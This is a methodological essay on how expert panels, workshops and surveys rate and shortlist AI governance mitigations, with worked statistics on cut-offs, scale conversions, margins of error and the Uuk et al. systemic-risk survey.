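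The votes did not produce clear priorities. The most highly rated proposals included education, investigative journalism and the exchange of good practice, none of which is specific to AI. Legislation was one of the most widely discussed options but was not rated among the most promising. Even experts who chose the same measure disagreed about the details. For systematic testing of AI systems, they variously suggested putting "global experts", "Europe", "industries" or an "AI coalition" in charge.

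Stahl and colleagues conclude that the debate needs a different framework that treats AI as part of a larger system of technologies, organisations and people. They may be right, but the study's design offers a simpler explanation for why the experts didn't agree more. Their task changed each round, from proposing measures to rating them to choosing three. They never rated the same list again after reading each other's reasons, so the feedback had little chance to bring their views closer.

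The way the team selected the final 15 probably mattered too. It averaged the scores for desirability, feasibility and probability, so a measure could do well because it was easy or already happening. A measure that scored 5 for desirability, 3 for feasibility and 2 for probability would average 3.3 and rank below one that scored 4 on all three, even though the panel considered the first more desirable. Experts gave ethical codes and high-level expert groups higher scores for probability than for desirability, as one would expect for measures that already exist. They rated enforcing human rights law as more desirable than feasible.

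The cut-off also separated measures with very similar scores, many less than 0.15 points apart. Stahl and colleagues warn that the data did not support an exact ranking. A measure just below the cut-off might have won many votes in the third round, but nobody could choose it. In a new study, the organiser could keep every measure within the margin of error of the cut-off, and have the panel rate desirability again before feasibility affects the list.

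### A meeting between two private ratings

In the **RAND/UCLA appropriateness method**, which medical panels use to judge when a procedure is worth its risks, panellists rate privately before and after a discussion. They receive a review of the evidence before the first rating, so they don't have to rely on memory or on studies their colleagues happen to mention.

Panelists rate each item from 1 to 9. At the meeting, each panelist receives a sheet that shows everyone's ratings without names and marks their own. The moderator can then spend most of the time on the items that divided the panel. The moderator doesn't try to make the panel agree, and a fixed formula turns the final ratings into verdicts.

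Panellists rate a medical procedure, such as a heart operation, separately for many types of patient, because it may help one group and harm another. An AI panel could similarly give audits one rating for models that anyone can download and another for models that customers can reach only through the developer's servers. It could also rate audits separately for large companies and small start-ups.

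A discussion is especially useful when experts disagree because they interpret the question differently. Suppose the nine experts on the audit law meet after their first rating. The cryptographer raises her objection about downloadable models, and the law professor asks which developers the law would cover. The discussion shows that the experts who gave high ratings were thinking only of attacks that use models from regulated companies. The moderator can split the item in two and have everyone rate both versions that afternoon. In a written Delphi, the organiser would have to notice the ambiguity from the experts' comments and then send out the new items in another round.

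A second vote also lets the organiser see what the discussion changed. If the cryptographer and the auditor now give the same rating for regulated companies, their earlier disagreement was mostly about the scope of the law. If they still differ, the organiser can ask for their reasons while both are in the room.

The meeting brings back some of the social pressure that written rounds avoid, and the sheets can encourage panellists to drift towards the group, since they show each one how far she is from the rest. A panel small enough for a discussion also can't include nearly the range of expertise in a study of 272 people. An organiser who wants both discussion and a wide range of expertise could collect first ratings from a large panel in writing, then invite a small group, including people from each side, to discuss only the items that divided the panel.

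## Turning ratings into a shortlist

Once the experts have finished, the organiser has a table of ratings and has to decide which rows to keep.

### Where to cut the list

Organisers usually start by reducing each item's ratings to a single number. The **mean** (the average) uses every rating and can rank a long list, but a few extreme ratings can change it a lot. Extreme ratings barely affect the **median** (the middle rating), but on a five-point scale it can take only a handful of values, so a list of 60 mitigations would have dozens of ties.

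The share of experts who agree, usually those who answer 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, is the easiest figure to explain to outsiders. However, it doesn't distinguish agreement from strong agreement, or a neutral 3 from a strongly negative 1. The share who place an item in their top ten measures priority, because experts are forced to choose between items. This share should be compared with what chance would produce. If experts choose ten of 27 measures at random, about 37% of them will pick any given measure, so a share of 40% doesn't show that experts favor it.

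The organiser then has to decide which items to keep. Keeping every item above a set score can produce a list of any length. Keeping a fixed number, such as the ten highest-rated items, guarantees a list of usable length but may include items the panel rated poorly. The organiser can also combine the two rules, for example by keeping at most ten items and dropping any that fewer than 60% of the panel favoured.

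The exact cut-off matters because scores tend to cluster. In *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020) had German patients rate 19 possible goals of their upcoming knee replacements twice, at most two weeks apart. The table shows how many goals passed on a five-point scale, where only "very important" counted.

| Share who must answer "very important" | Goals that pass, first time | Goals that pass, second time |
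| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 60% | 14 | 15 |
| More than 70% | 9 | 13 |
| More than 75% | 6 | 7 |
| More than 80% | 1 | 1 |
| More than 90% | 0 | 0 |

Four more goals passed the 70% cut-off the second time, although nobody had shown the patients any feedback. The patients also rated the goals on three-point and nine-point scales, and in the first survey 14 and 15 goals passed the 75% cut-off on these, compared with six on the five-point scale. (Part of that gap comes from the definition of a pass. On the nine-point scale, 7, 8 and 9 all counted.)

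An organiser who sees the ratings before setting the cut-off can choose one that lets a favourite through. Grant, Booth and Khodyakov (2018), in *Lack of preregistered analysis plans allows unacceptable data mining*, warn about this kind of search in Delphi studies. Organisers have many rules to choose from. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, an overview of earlier reviews, mentions one review that found 11 statistical definitions of consensus and another that found cut-offs from 20% to 100%. Organisers can easily prevent this problem by writing down and dating their rule before the first rating comes in.

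### Split panels and indifferent panels

None of these rules shows how far experts disagree. Take again the ten made-up experts who rated six mitigations.

| Mitigation | Ratings | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third-party audit | eight 5s, two 2s | 4.4 | 5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Staged release | seven 5s, one 4, two 2s | 4.3 | 5 | 1.2 | 1 |
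| Reporting incidents | one 5, nine 4s | 4.1 | 4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Publishing a document on the model | ten 4s | 4.0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pausing training | five 5s, five 1s | 3.0 | 3 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Paying outsiders who find flaws | ten 3s | 3.0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The **standard deviation** is roughly the typical distance between a rating and the mean. More exactly, it is the square root of the average squared distance. On a five-point scale it runs from 0, when everyone gives the same rating, to 2, when half the panel answers 1 and the other half 5. The **interquartile range** is the distance between the ratings a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ordered list.

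The pause and the payments have the same mean rating because the pause's high and low ratings cancel out. They also have the same median, 3, although nobody gave the pause that rating. Either measure of spread distinguishes them.

The interquartile range can miss a small minority that the standard deviation reflects. For the audit, the interquartile range is 0, as if everyone agreed, because the two experts who gave it a 2 fall in the bottom quarter of ratings, which the calculation ignores.

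A **consensus criterion** turns figures like these into a yes or no. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 health studies and found that 81% used the percentage of experts who agreed as the criterion. Other criteria combine an average, such as the median, with a measure of how widely the ratings vary. For *Guidelines for Data Acquisition, Quality and Curation for Observational Research Designs (DAQCORD)*, a Delphi panel on medical data rated each item on several dimensions from 1 to 5. A median of at least 4 counted as a good rating, and an interquartile range above 2 counted as a lack of consensus. The audit would easily meet the requirements for both a good rating and consensus.

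In *A new trial monitoring plan (TMP) template for clinical trials*, an item passed if at least 70% of the panel called it critical and fewer than 15% called it unimportant. The audit would fail a version of this rule that counts ratings of 4 and 5 as support and 1 and 2 as opposition, because 80% are in favour but 20% are against. This second rule lets a minority of 15% or more block an item, which suits a joint commitment.

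Another option is an entropy-based measure of agreement, which *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* uses. It equals 1 when everyone gives the same answer and falls as the answers spread over more categories. But it ignores the order of the categories, so a panel split evenly between 3 and 4 would get the same score as one split evenly between 1 and 5. This makes it seem a poor choice for Likert ratings.

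### When a 5 counts for a hundred

*AI Security Priorities* used unequal steps for its five-point importance scale, converting workshop ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to -10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them.

Suppose two panels of ten each rate a different project. Panel A gives ten 4s, and panel B gives seven 3s and three 5s.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of the original ratings | 4.0 | (7 × 3 + 3 × 5) / 10 = 3.6 |
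| Share who answer 4 or 5 | 100% | 30% |
| Mean after conversion | 10 | (7 × 1 + 3 × 100) / 10 = 30.7 |

Panel A's project scores higher on the original ratings, but panel B's scores three times as high as panel A's after conversion. The order would still reverse if a 5 were worth less than a hundred points, as long as the step from 4 to 5 were more than two and a third times as large as the step from 3 to 4.

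The study's appendix gives the converted means and standard deviations to two decimal places, precise enough to work out how many experts gave each rating. Nine of the 14 participants rated a national strategy to deter attacks on AI systems, and 11 rated confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs.

| Project | Ratings | Original mean | Converted mean | Rank for importance |
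| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National deterrence strategy | four 5s, two 4s, two 3s, one 2 | 4.00 | 46.89 | 1 |
| Confidential computing | four 5s, seven 4s | 4.36 | 42.73 | 4 |

Everyone who rated confidential computing gave it at least a 4, while a third of those who rated the deterrence strategy gave it a 3 or less. The deterrence strategy still ranked first because its four 5s came from a smaller group.

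There is a good case for the conversion. According to the appendix, the numbers are based on the descriptions participants saw next to each score. If the guide described a 5 as far more important than a 4, treating the steps as equal would misrepresent what the experts meant. Importance also plausibly varies by much more than a factor of five. One project might prevent the theft of a leading model while another clarifies terminology, and a funder may prefer a 30% chance of an exceptional project to the certainty of a fairly good one. The team also wanted to divide importance by effort, which makes little sense when a useless project still scores 1.

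The case against giving a 5 ten times the points of a 4 starts with research on how people use rating scales. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, showed that when researchers compare the average happiness of two groups, some stretching of the scale will almost always reverse the result. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, replied that most such reversals need a strongly uneven scale, and that people seem to treat the steps as roughly equal. Their evidence only partly counts against the conversion, because the workshop's participants had written descriptions to go by. But the appendix doesn't quote those descriptions, so readers can't check whether they justify the tenfold difference.

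A more practical objection is that the conversion lets the experts who give 5s largely determine the ranking. The step from 4 to 5 covers 90 of the scale's 110 points. If one of the seven experts who gave confidential computing a 4 had given it a 5, its mean would have risen to 50.9, ranking it first. Some people give 5s freely and others almost never do, and with about a dozen raters per project these differences don't average out.

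Kaiser and Vendrik's analysis also suggests a simple check. For each score from 2 up, the organiser can compare the share of experts who gave each of two items at least that score. If one item is ahead or level at every score, no conversion that keeps the scores in order can put it behind. Reporting incidents (one 5, nine 4s) passes this test against publishing a document (ten 4s). Neither the deterrence strategy nor confidential computing passes it against the other, because the first has a larger share of 5s and the second a larger share of 4s and above. For pairs like that, the organiser should report the order under both the original and the converted scores, and perhaps under a milder conversion too. If the steps between the lower scores were equal, the step from 4 to 5 would have to be about five and a half times as large as each of them before the deterrence strategy overtook confidential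 computing.

### Dividing importance by effort

The study's second ranking, for cost-effectiveness, comes from this formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The seven experts interviewed after the workshop estimated effort, which covers organisational difficulty as well as money. To identify existing efforts, two researchers searched papers, reports, company blogs and code repositories from about the past five years. They counted only work aimed at the specific project and large enough to make substantial progress on it, leaving out student projects and hackathon demonstrations.

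The "+ 1" stands for the new project that somebody might start. If three groups already work on a problem, a fourth gets credit for a quarter of the value. Adding 1 also prevents division by zero. Dividing by the number of groups reflects the reasonable idea that money often does more good where nobody else is working. But it treats every group as equally capable, so three struggling efforts lower a project's score as much as three excellent ones. It also lowers the scores of broad projects, since a whole field of engineering will have more existing efforts than a single website.

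Dividing a project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives the bottom half of the formula, which the study doesn't publish.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Implied effort × (existing efforts + 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 | 3.8 |
| Auditing protocols | 36.83 | 1.74 | 21 |
| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | 39 |
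| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | 0.18 | 260 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 | 1,500 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | 2,100 |

Confidential computing scores about five times as high on importance as the resource hub, but its implied denominator is about 450 to 750 times as large (the range is wide because the 0.02 is rounded). The cost-effectiveness ranking therefore depends far more on effort and existing work than on importance, the only part that the workshop participants judged.

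It is unclear how the experts scored effort. Each used a rubric during an hour-long interview, and the researchers averaged the scores without adjusting them, but the appendix doesn't include the rubric. An ordinary scale from 1 to 5 seems unlikely because it could explain at most a fivefold difference. The two researchers would have had to find more than 300 substantial efforts on confidential computing to account for the rest, and according to the appendix, the counts of existing efforts had the least influence of the three factors. The effort scores probably covered a very wide range, perhaps because the rubric used something like working time or assigned widely spaced numbers to its answers.

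That matters because one extreme rating can distort the average on such a scale. If six experts put a project's effort at 100 and the seventh says 10,000, the average is about 1,500, which cuts the project's calculated cost-effectiveness by a factor of 15. The median would stay at 100. Anyone who reuses the formula should publish the effort rubric and check whether medians give a similar ranking.

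The top of the ranking is also fragile because a single expert's rating can determine first place. Twelve experts rated the importance of the resource hub, giving it one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1, for an original mean of 2.75. After conversion these ratings add up to 105 points, 100 of which come from the single 5. If that expert had answered 4, the hub's importance would have fallen from 8.75 to 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness from 2.29 to about 0.33, moving it from first place to outside the top ten.

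The ranking supports a hub much less strongly than its first place suggests. A hub may still be a good idea, because it is cheap and a foundation with a small budget could reasonably try it.

### From two top tens to 18 areas

Only one project, auditing protocols, made both top tens on the published scores, which fits Irregular's remark that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. The appendix also lists the risk management framework for AI agents in both, but the framework's importance score of 33.14 puts it 11th, the rank given in a later paragraph of the same appendix.

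The number of overlapping projects affects the count of 18.

| Step | With one project on both lists | With two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two top tens, counting shared projects once | 19 | 18 |
| Merge three projects on sharing information and incidents into one | 17 | 16 |
| Add the project ranked 11th for cost-effectiveness | 18 | 17 |

So the final total of 18 is right if only one project overlaps, and the appendix's description contains a slip.

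After the merger, the researchers added an extra project to restore the balance between the two lists. They first considered the project ranked 11th for importance, the risk management framework, but it was already on the shortlist because of its cost-effectiveness, so they added government background checks for staff with sensitive access.

These changes also affect the top-ten lists in the executive summary. The merger freed a place on the importance list, so the risk management framework took tenth place. The cost-effectiveness list leaves out auditing protocols, which scored second, and ends with background checks, which scored 11th. A note in the appendix explains the omission, but a reader of the summary alone would conclude that auditing protocols were not especially cost-effective.

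### Margins of error

A different set of equally qualified experts would have given somewhat different ratings. For a share, such as the percentage of experts in favour, the usual estimate of the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p × (1 - p) / n), where p is the share and n is the number of raters.

| Raters | Share in favour | Approximate margin | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 60% | 25 points | 35% to 85% |
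| 76 | 60% | 11 points | 49% to 71% |

If 60% of 15 raters support a measure, support among similar experts could be anywhere from a third to nearly all. Using 75 raters would reduce the margin of error by only a little more than half.

The formula assumes a random sample, but expert panels are purposive samples. Schifano and Niederberger point out that Delphi studies are not intended to be statistically representative. The margin still roughly indicates how much the result would have changed if the organiser had recruited other people of the same kind. It doesn't account for bias in who was invited or who accepted.

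That kind of bias can be large. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, analysed the scores that 91 experts gave to 205 ideas for research on newborn health. One criterion was whether the results would reach the most vulnerable groups. The median score on it, out of 100, was 72 among experts in low- and middle-income countries and 48 among those in high-income countries. A reader could not tell from a margin of error that most of a panel came from one of these two groups of countries.

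Yoshida and colleagues also tested how stable a shortlist is. They drew 1,000 random panels of each size from the 91 experts, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and compared each panel's top 20 ideas with the top 20 of all 91 experts. Panels of 15 typically matched 12 of the 20 ideas. Panels of 55 matched 15, and larger ones did barely better. Two lists drawn at random would share about two. The order of the full list stabilized sooner, reaching a correlation of 0.95 by 45 experts. A moderately large panel can therefore be quite reliable about which ideas are generally strong or weak, even though a quarter of its shortlist may differ from the full group's. The ideas that differ are presumably mostly those close to the cutoff.

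AI studies often have far fewer raters per item. The IAPS survey ranks research areas by average importance multiplied by average tractability. Research on predicting which abilities emerge as models grow came first, with a perfect 5.00 for importance from three raters. If one of them had answered 3, the area would have dropped to sixth, just below research on detecting hidden capabilities, which had 16 ratings. Small groups produce extreme averages more often than large ones, so areas with few raters tend to land near the top or bottom of a ranking.

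The survey also used a cut-off, an average score of at least 4 on each question. But two of the 15 areas it lists as most promising miss the cut-off, with tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50. IAPS asks readers to treat the results as "directional".

### Tiers instead of ranks

In *AI Security Priorities*, the ten highest importance scores range from 46.9 down to 35.2, a span of less than 12 points. The margin of error for the deterrence strategy is about 31 points either way. The ratings are too imprecise to justify the 1 to 10 numbering of these projects, and several projects just outside the top ten, with scores around 33, belong in the same group.

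A better way to report such results is in tiers. An organiser can follow Yoshida and colleagues and draw 1,000 panels at random from the real one, apply the cutting rule to each, and count how often each mitigation makes the shortlist. Mitigations that make it at least 90% of the time could form the top tier, and those that make it less than 10% of the time could form the bottom one. The rest would fall in between. Listing mitigations alphabetically within each tier avoids implying a rank. The organiser should also publish the scores with their margins, as the study of pandemic preparedness did for its 42 scorers.

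A funder who can afford only five measures may find three or twelve in the top tier. If there are only three, the organiser can ask more experts about just the middle tier, which takes much less of their time than rating the whole list again. If there are twelve, the funder can choose among them using criteria the panel did not assess, such as whether a capable team is ready to start.

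## One list put through a workshop and a survey

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) put a long list of AI mitigations through a workshop and then a survey. They published the list before and after the workshop, so readers can follow individual measures from one stage to the next. They wanted to inform the guidance that the European Union was preparing under its AI Act, which uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. Their affiliation matters because the team's own judgement shaped the list at several points.

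The largest cut came before outside experts had rated any measures. The team read academic papers, company reports and policy documents, and narrowed the list from 110 measures to 37. Its criteria included whether experts had recommended a measure for similar risks and whether some companies already used it. These criteria are sensible for a practical list, but they make it harder for an untried idea to get in.

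On 14 June 2024 the team held a workshop at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Before the workshop, fifteen participants rated how well each of the 37 measures would reduce systemic risk in general. They rated thresholds for intolerable risk highest, followed by more investment in safety relative to capabilities, risk assessments before deployment, third-party audits and whistleblower protections.

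Labels that identify AI-generated content came last, just below deepfake restrictions, dual control (at least two people must approve critical decisions), automatic limits on users with a history of misuse, and ethics reviews.

All these ratings came before the discussion, and the team published no second set. The "workshop ranking" is therefore the result of a small survey, and readers can't tell whether the discussion changed anyone's mind.

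### From 37 measures to 27

After the workshop, the team shortened the list to 27 measures for the main survey. The following account of what happened to each measure comes from comparing the two lists.

| Change | Measures on the list of 37 | Entries on the list of 27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continued on their own | 23, including third-party audits, whistleblower protections, bug bounties, safety drills and input and output filtering | 23 |
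| Absorbed into an existing measure | Staged release before open-sourcing, which became part of deploying powerful models in stages | None of its own |
| Merged | Safety incident reports, and sharing of security information | 1 |
| Merged | Board risk committee, chief risk officer, internal audits, ethics reviews and dual control | 1, called "risk-focused governance structures" |
| Dropped | Six, including labels for AI-generated content, deepfake restrictions, limits on users with a history of misuse, audits of training data and publication of risk assessments | None |
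| Added | None | 2 |

Uuk and colleagues write that they used insights from the early ratings to refine the list, but they give no reasons for individual changes. The last five entries on the published list of 37 are the five lowest-rated measures, ordered from highest to lowest, so the whole list probably follows the ratings. If it does, low ratings can't explain every change, because the team dropped the measure on publishing risk assessments, which ranked 15th, but kept unlearning (removing a specific harmful ability from a trained model), which ranked 29th. In the main survey, fewer experts put unlearning in their top ten than any other measure.

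The governance measures are the oddest case. The team bundled all five into one of its eight final recommendations, though two of them, dual control and ethics reviews, had been in the early bottom five. If the list does follow the ranking, the other three were in the bottom ten too. One participant wrote that recent events at OpenAI showed how ineffective ethics reviews can be, and another wrote that dual control fails if nobody has vetted the two people properly.

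This could be reasonable. An internal audit team is more useful if it has a board committee to report to, so experts may think well of the bundle and poorly of its parts. But an expert could also have supported the bundle because of just one component. A company that can afford a chief risk officer or an ethics board, but not both, can't tell from the result which to choose.

The team did not merge two similar measures in the list of 27, one giving vetted researchers access to models and the other giving vetted external researchers advanced access. Both were rated very highly, and the advanced version had the highest agreement of all 27 measures on bias and discrimination. But when the 76 experts had to pick ten measures, only 27 chose the ordinary version and 30 the advanced one. Uuk and colleagues suggest that measures like these may add less once others are in place. Another possibility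 is that experts saw little point in using two of their ten choices on such similar measures.

Between 30 and 57 experts chose at least one of the two access measures, and 37 chose the combined governance measures. If the team had combined the access measures and kept the governance measures separate, the recommendations might well have included researcher access and left out ethics boards.

The people who rated labels and deepfake restrictions before they were dropped were attending a conference on AI safety, and they rated each measure against systemic risk as a whole. One called labels "narrowly useful", since bad actors can turn to open-source models. The main survey then asked separately about harm to democratic processes, which a narrowly useful measure against fake content might have suited well. Thirteen specialists in AI and democracy answered that survey, but they could not rate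 either measure because both had been dropped.

### Who answered the survey

The team invited 303 experts, and 76 of them (25%) answered. Another 29 started the survey but didn't finish it. Its length may be part of the reason, since rating 27 measures against four risks takes 108 answers, not counting comments.

| Characteristic | Share of the 303 invited | Share of the 76 who answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
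| Academia | 37.6% | 40.8% |
| Nonprofit sector | 34.0% | 39.5% |
| Industry | 17.2% | 7.9% |
| Specialists in AI safety | 35.6% | 38.2% |
| Living in the United States | 54.1% | 40.8% |
| Senior level | 33.1% | 25.0% |

Six of the about 52 people surveyed in industry responded, a rate of 12%, compared with 27% in academia and 29% in the nonprofit sector. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed practical knowledge of how to carry out the measures, and that respondents may be more worried about AI than those who didn't respond.

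Besides the 29 specialists in AI safety, the panel had 14 in discrimination and bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and eight in critical infrastructure. Everyone rated all four risks, so most of the ratings on CBRN risks, for example, came from people who specialised in something else, although they could answer "I don't know".

The survey covered models above the EU's threshold for training compute, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Models have become far more capable since then, so the results are best read as a record of what experts thought in 2024. Their opinions on technical measures such as unlearning are probably more out of date than those on whistleblower protections.

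### What the experts preferred

Experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would "effectively reduce" each of the four risks. They then chose the ten measures that they thought would together reduce systemic risks most. The table lists the 13 measures that more than 40% of the experts chose. The percentages under each risk show the share of experts who agreed somewhat or strongly.

| Measure | Chose it in their ten | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias and discrimination | Recommended |
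| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 49 (64%) | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% | Yes |
| Incident reports and security information sharing | 42 (55%) | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections | 41 (54%) | 72% | 66% | 75% | 70% | Yes |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 40 (53%) | 82% | 70% | 86% | 78% | Yes |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 37 (49%) | 74% | 59% | 79% | 63% | Yes |
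| Prohibiting high-stakes applications | 35 (46%) | 61% | 46% | 55% | 41% | No |
| Intolerable risk thresholds | 34 (45%) | 72% | 51% | 78% | 54% | Yes |
| External assessment of testing procedures | 34 (45%) | 79% | 63% | 83% | 74% | Yes |
| Input and output filtering | 32 (42%) | 68% | 51% | 84% | 66% | Yes |
| Investment in safety relative to capabilities | 31 (41%) | 71% | 62% | 79% | 70% | No |
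| Deploying powerful models in stages | 31 (41%) | 59% | 51% | 62% | 58% | No |
| Advanced information security | 31 (41%) | 63% | 49% | 66% | 36% | No |
| Capability restrictions | 31 (41%) | 72% | 49% | 75% | 33% | No |

Incident reporting received the highest ratings for three of the four risks, but audits won the top-ten vote by seven people, a lead within the margin of error.

The differences between risks are harder to dismiss. Three-quarters of the experts thought that restricting a model's capabilities, for example by limiting its autonomy or tool use, would help against CBRN risks, but only a third thought it would help against bias. This makes sense because a chatbot can treat people unfairly without browsing the web. Careful selection of training data had 71% agreement for CBRN risks, 66% for bias and 41% for risks to democratic processes. The 15 people at the workshop answered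 only a single question about systemic risk, which could not show these differences.

In the early ratings, participants could rate a measure "extremely effective", but no measure got that rating from a majority of the 15. The main survey instead asked experts whether they agreed that a measure would help, so the 91% agreement on incident reporting shows that most expected it to help, but not how much.

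AI safety specialists and experts from other fields also split sharply in the top-ten vote over risk assessments *before development*, which developers carry out before they train a model. Of the 47 experts from other fields, 24 chose these assessments, compared with only two of the 29 AI safety specialists. This split, which doesn't appear in the list of recommendations, may be due to concerns that experts raised in their comments. Several doubted that anyone can forecast which abilities will emerge from training, and others worried that companies would use a favourable forecast to justify training a dangerous model.

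The safety specialists may know something about forecasting that the others don't, and in a meeting someone could have asked them about this. The measure got 34% overall and was left out of the recommendations, although a panel with fewer safety specialists would probably have ranked it much higher.

### From 27 measures to eight

Uuk and colleagues based their eight recommendations on how often experts put a measure in their top ten and how strongly they agreed with it across the four risks. They did not publish a rule for combining the two, but they report that more than 40% of experts chose each of the eight and that each had over 50% agreement for every risk.

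Ten measures in the table meet both conditions, but two of them, investment in safety relative to capabilities and deploying models in stages, were not recommended. The investment measure came second among the 15 workshop participants and had at least 62% agreement for every risk, while two of the recommended measures, filtering and intolerable risk thresholds, fell to 51% for democratic processes. But 31 people put the investment measure in their top ten, one fewer than chose filtering, so an unstated minimum of 32 would explain why it was left out.

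The paper's abstract highlights three mitigations (audits, incident reporting and risk assessments before deployment) for having more than 60% agreement on every risk and more than 40% in the top-ten vote. Whistleblower protections, external assessment of testing procedures and investment in safety also meet both thresholds, so the thresholds don't set the first three apart. Those three may still deserve the emphasis, since they rank high on most measures of support.

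The experts did not choose these eight measures as a set. By the vote totals, the average expert's top ten included about four of the eight, while picking ten measures at random would give about three. The survey asked for a "combination", but the team counted each measure separately and published nothing on which ones people chose together. Experts who picked audits may also have tended to pick thresholds, so that a failed audit would have consequences, but the published totals can't show whether they did.

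The EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 has since adopted at least two of the eight, risk assessment and incident reporting, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code also asks for internal reporting channels, which ASIS International describes, but these fall short of full whistleblower protection. Two of the vice-chairs who led the drafting had contributed to the study, one as a respondent and one as a reviewer, so the code isn't independent confirmation of the results.

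### Assuming a competent regulator

Experts taking the survey had to assume that every measure was "legally required, well-executed, and overseen by a competent regulator". This assumption gives every expert the same scenario to rate and keeps predictions about politics out of the answers.

But it leaves out the problems that the workshop participants had worried about most. They had stressed that much of a measure's effect depends on how well people carry it out, and that many measures stop working if companies with an interest in the result control them. Because the survey's answers are about each measure at its best, policymakers cannot use them to tell which measures still do some good when done badly and which become useless or misleading.

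The assumption that a measure is "well-executed" also makes the feasibility results hard to use, because an expert who has accepted it has little reason to call the measure infeasible. According to Uuk and colleagues, at least 91% of experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. The survey also defined "not feasible" narrowly, to mean that the science or technology was too immature for anyone to carry out the measure robustly. Cost, a shortage of auditors and opposition in parliament didn't count.

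The layout of the questionnaire raised the figures further. "Not feasible" was one of seven possible answers to the question about effectiveness, so an expert who thought a measure was promising but technically premature could report only one of those opinions. The team also counted every other answer, including "I don't know", as a judgment that the measure was feasible. Unlearning is listed as 92% feasible, even though between 25% and 30% of experts answered "I don't know" on each risk.

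The published percentages are probably shares of all the ratings a measure received across the four risks, rather than shares of experts. They move in steps of about a third of a percentage point, whereas one expert out of 76 would be 1.3 points. If so, an expert who thought unlearning was feasible for weapons knowledge but not for bias would count partly for the measure and partly against it.

Only 24 of the 76 experts commented on feasibility, and they expressed much less confidence than the percentages suggest. They described unlearning as too new and not robust enough, and doubted that it could remove bias, which is entangled with the rest of a model's knowledge. Some thought filtering training data would take a lot of labour and might make models less capable. These experts saw safety drills as useful for sudden emergencies but hard to design for slow harm to democracy.

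The assumption that a law already exists may also help explain why audits ranked first in this survey but near the bottom in RAND's Delphi study, which took political feasibility into account.

### What the workshop and the survey each added

The workshop was most useful for its ideas about how to ask the survey questions. Participants argued that no single measure is enough and that developers need a combination, which may be why the survey asked for a combination of ten. They also doubted self-regulation, and the survey correspondingly assumed a regulator. One participant wrote that thresholds for intolerable risk would be effective "if identified by legitimate 3rd parties", and the final recommendation is that a third party should set them.

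Participants also asked for more specific measures and more empirical evidence, and pointed out that outsiders often lack the information they need to check what a company does. But the summary of the discussion doesn't show how many participants held each view, or whether anyone disagreed.

The survey added the ratings for separate risks, the top-ten vote and around 120 pages of comments. Some of the comments are practical enough to help improve the measures. Experts compared incident reporting to the system used in aviation and wanted it to include near misses, while one warned that regulators could get more reports than they can handle. They said that audits lack standard tests and need independent auditors. Many thought risk assessments depend heavily on who carries them out, since a company's own staff have reasons to favour release.

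The team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model, to help spot patterns in the comments and shorten the summaries, and people then checked the results. The summaries mostly use words like "several" and "some", so they show the range of arguments but not how common each one was.

Experts also proposed measures missing from the list, including fines, liability for damage and taxes on technology companies to pay for outside safety work. Governments would impose most of these on companies, whereas the survey covered what companies themselves should do. Nobody rated the suggestions, because experts submitted them with their final answers.

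The recommendations still contain one tension between the two stages. Uuk and colleagues list risk-focused governance structures among their eight measures, but they also write that experts considered purely internal measures like these less effective without independent oversight. The measure may belong on the list if the assumed regulator is in place, but a reader who takes the list without that assumption gets internal committees that nobody outside checks.

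The two rankings overlap heavily. Four of the early top five measures are among the final eight, and the other had one vote fewer than a measure that made the list. But the study was not a test of workshops against surveys, so the overlap does not show that asking 15 people in California was enough.

The study can't support that conclusion, or the opposite one, because too much changed between the stages. The workshop participants came from an AI safety conference, while most of the later respondents worked in other fields. The list got shorter, several items changed meaning, the scale went from effectiveness to agreement, and one general risk became four. Both rankings also came from questionnaires, and the discussion, which was the only distinctively workshop part of the process, produced no scores.

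Any single difference is hard to explain. Intolerable risk thresholds, for example, ranked first before the workshop but joint seventh in the later top-ten vote. The workshop discussion could have exposed a weakness in them, but few or none of the later voters may have heard it. The new panel is a more likely cause, since 16 of the 29 safety specialists chose thresholds, compared with only 18 of the other 47 experts. Clearer wording or competition from two new measures could also have contributed.

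## Experiments comparing meetings with written panels

An organiser could separate the effect of discussion from the effect of who is on the panel by randomly assigning experts to workshops, Delphi panels and one-round surveys, giving them all the same list of mitigations, and comparing the results. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI mitigations, and even ordinary Delphi studies of AI governance are rare. The evidence comes from other subjects, mostly brainstorming by students, medical guidelines and quiz questions, and some of it applies to AI mitigations much better than the rest.

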